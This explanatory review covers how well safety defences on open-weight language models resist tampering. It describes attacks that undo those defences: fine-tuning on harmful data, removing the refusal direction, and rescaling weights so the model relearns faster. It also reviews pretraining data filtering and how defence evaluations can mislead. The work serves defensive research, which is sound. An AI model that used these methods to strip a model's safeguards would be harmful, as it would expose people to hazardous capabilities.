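The developer has to choose which attacks to simulate before release, and a real attacker can then choose a different one. A test that repeats a simulated attack shows only that the training worked against that attack. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) reviewed 15 defences against malicious fine-tuning and found that each assumes a limited attacker, for example one who makes only small changes to the weights or trains for only a few steps.

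They then gave the attacker more time. They applied six of the defences to four models and fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs at each of three learning rates. All 72 runs made the model more harmful, but that count includes even tiny increases, so the average rise of 0.372 in StrongREJECT score is more informative. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, all six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one. However, one defence kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and some runs recovered harmful answers only by damaging the model's general ability.

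Hossain and colleagues show that a defence can look much stronger under one test than another. They tuned a method called Booster against a weak attack that used at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. On Qwen 3 8B, Booster cut the StrongREJECT score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After full-strength LoRA fine-tuning, every defended model in the same experiment scored at least 0.82. A developer who published only the first result could have claimed near-complete protection using accurate numbers.

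One response is to train against longer attacks. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for many steps and records the total change in the weights. It then trains the model to stay safe with that change added, reusing the same change over many training steps to save compute. The benefit depended on the attacker's data. After fine-tuning on one harmful dataset, the attack success rate on AdvBench was 18.2% with PATCHER and 56.0% with ordinary safety training. After fine-tuning on another, the rates were 71.4% and 76.1%. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in both cases, at 91.2% and 97.0%.

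An attacker can also succeed without fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues removed the refusal direction from versions of Llama 3.1 8B protected by TAR and by SEAM, a method that makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general ability. On AdvBench, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 96% for SEAM and from 4% to 62% for TAR.

In those rates, a request counts as broken if any of 96 edits worked, while the figures without an attack come from a single try. A fairer comparison uses the one edit that did best on a separate set of requests, which reached 84% for SEAM but only 30% for TAR. The evidence on TAR is also less consistent, since the paper gives both 33% and 77% for the same search on another benchmark. SEAM's answers came from knowledge that the defence had left in the model, because the edit contained no harmful information.

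### Filtering the pretraining data

If training after pretraining mostly suppresses knowledge, a developer can instead try to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues checked every pretraining document against a list of terms linked to hazardous biology. In the strictest version, they dropped every document with at least two of the terms, or 8.42% of the total. In a milder version, they used a small language model to classify some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

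The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous papers. That is a modest attack in absolute terms, and took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues expect suitable data to be harder for an attacker to get than computing power, and point out that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering training data doesn't stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. When the researchers put a relevant abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. Filtering also seems to work better against harmful knowledge than against harmful tendencies. Models trained on data without toxic text were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour, perhaps because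 abusive behaviour requires no specialist knowledge.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute that the filtered models' resistance comes from missing knowledge. They point out that different weights can produce the same outputs. An attention head multiplies queries by keys, so doubling all the query weights and halving all the key weights leaves every output unchanged, but it changes how fast the model learns.

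Suppose a query is 2 and a key is 3, and an attacker wants to raise their product, 6. A gradient step of size 0.01 adds 0.03 to the query and 0.02 to the key, which raises the product to 6.13. Multiplying the query by 8 and dividing the key by 8 gives 16 and 0.375, and the product is still 6. But a step of the same size now adds 0.00375 to the query and 0.16 to the key, and the product rises to 8.56.

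Rosati and colleagues tried this on two of O'Brien's models, one with the strict filter and one with no filter. They fine-tuned each model on part of WMDP-Bio for 293 steps and also tested it on questions it had not seen.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original weights | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, original weights | 58.5% | 45.3% |
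| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

They conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance once the scale of the weights is taken into account, but the experiment doesn't quite support that. The rescaled filtered model caught up on the training questions but stayed six points behind on unseen ones, although that gap is uncertain with only three runs each. The comparison also gives the filtered model a favourable scale but tests the unfiltered one only at its original scale or an unfavourable one. The attack was also much shorter than O'Brien's, at 293 steps of plain gradient descent compared with 10,000 steps.

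They make a stronger point mathematically, by constructing a model that has no information about the right answers yet learns them in a single step, because everything else it needs is already in place. A model can therefore relearn knowledge quickly even after it has been removed. Slow relearning doesn't prove removal either, since rescaling slowed the unfiltered model without removing any knowledge. Deeb and Roger's test largely avoids this problem because it checks whether a model recovers facts that the attacker never supplied.

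Relearning speed also depends on how recovery is measured. Glarou and Jaggi measured how much medical text a filtered model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered one. Their 1-billion-parameter model needed about 100,000 tokens, whereas O'Brien's models withstood 305 million. Predicting medical text depends partly on vocabulary and style, which a model can learn faster than the facts needed to answer questions.

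On that measure, unlearning after pretraining raised the requirement to only 150,000 tokens. Glarou and Jaggi's method, which uses one in every 50 training steps to make the model worse at predicting medical text, raised it to 2.09 million. Its advantage over filtering alone was about 20-fold in this model but only threefold in their smallest. Nobody has shown whether the advantage keeps growing in models hundreds of times larger.

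Filtering also has practical limits. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) notes that developers struggle to label hazardous text accurately at the scale of a pretraining set. It discusses methods that steer hazardous knowledge into a chosen part of the network during training, so the developer can later delete that part. One of these methods worked even when only half of the harmful examples were labeled. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens instead of whole documents, because useful documents often contain unwanted passages.

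Large developers already filter training data. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the safety measures. Much of this ability evidently comes from general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Neither model had been tampered with, so the scores don't show how much fine-tuning would close the gap.

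### Grading a defence against an attack it was not meant to stop

Safety training can be useful even if someone with the weights can undo it. Fine-tuning defeated latent adversarial training in TamperBench, but Sheshadri and colleagues used this training mainly to make jailbreak prompts fail, and it worked against the attacks they tried. The same model can resist jailbreak prompts and still be vulnerable to fine-tuning. A company that keeps its weights private needs resistance to jailbreak prompts but may not need resistance to fine-tuning.

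The fair test of a defence for hosted models is the strongest available prompt attack. IHO's complete success against a model hardened this way is therefore evidence against using the method for that purpose, but the fine-tuning scores are not.

A white-box result is still useful to such a company if it shows that the model has kept the capability, because safety then depends on the refusals and filters.

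*Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) explicitly aims to stop attackers from removing the refusal direction with the free tools that most people use. It assumes an attacker who knows about the defence and can adapt to it, but does no fine-tuning. Breaking a model defended this way by fine-tuning it would not refute the paper's claim, but it would matter to a developer deciding whether to release the weights, because real attackers can choose any method.

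Open-weight models also need to resist tampering, but developers rarely publish evidence that they do. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. It says research on tamper resistance has concentrated on fine-tuning, and calls for tests that also cover steering, pruning and other edits.
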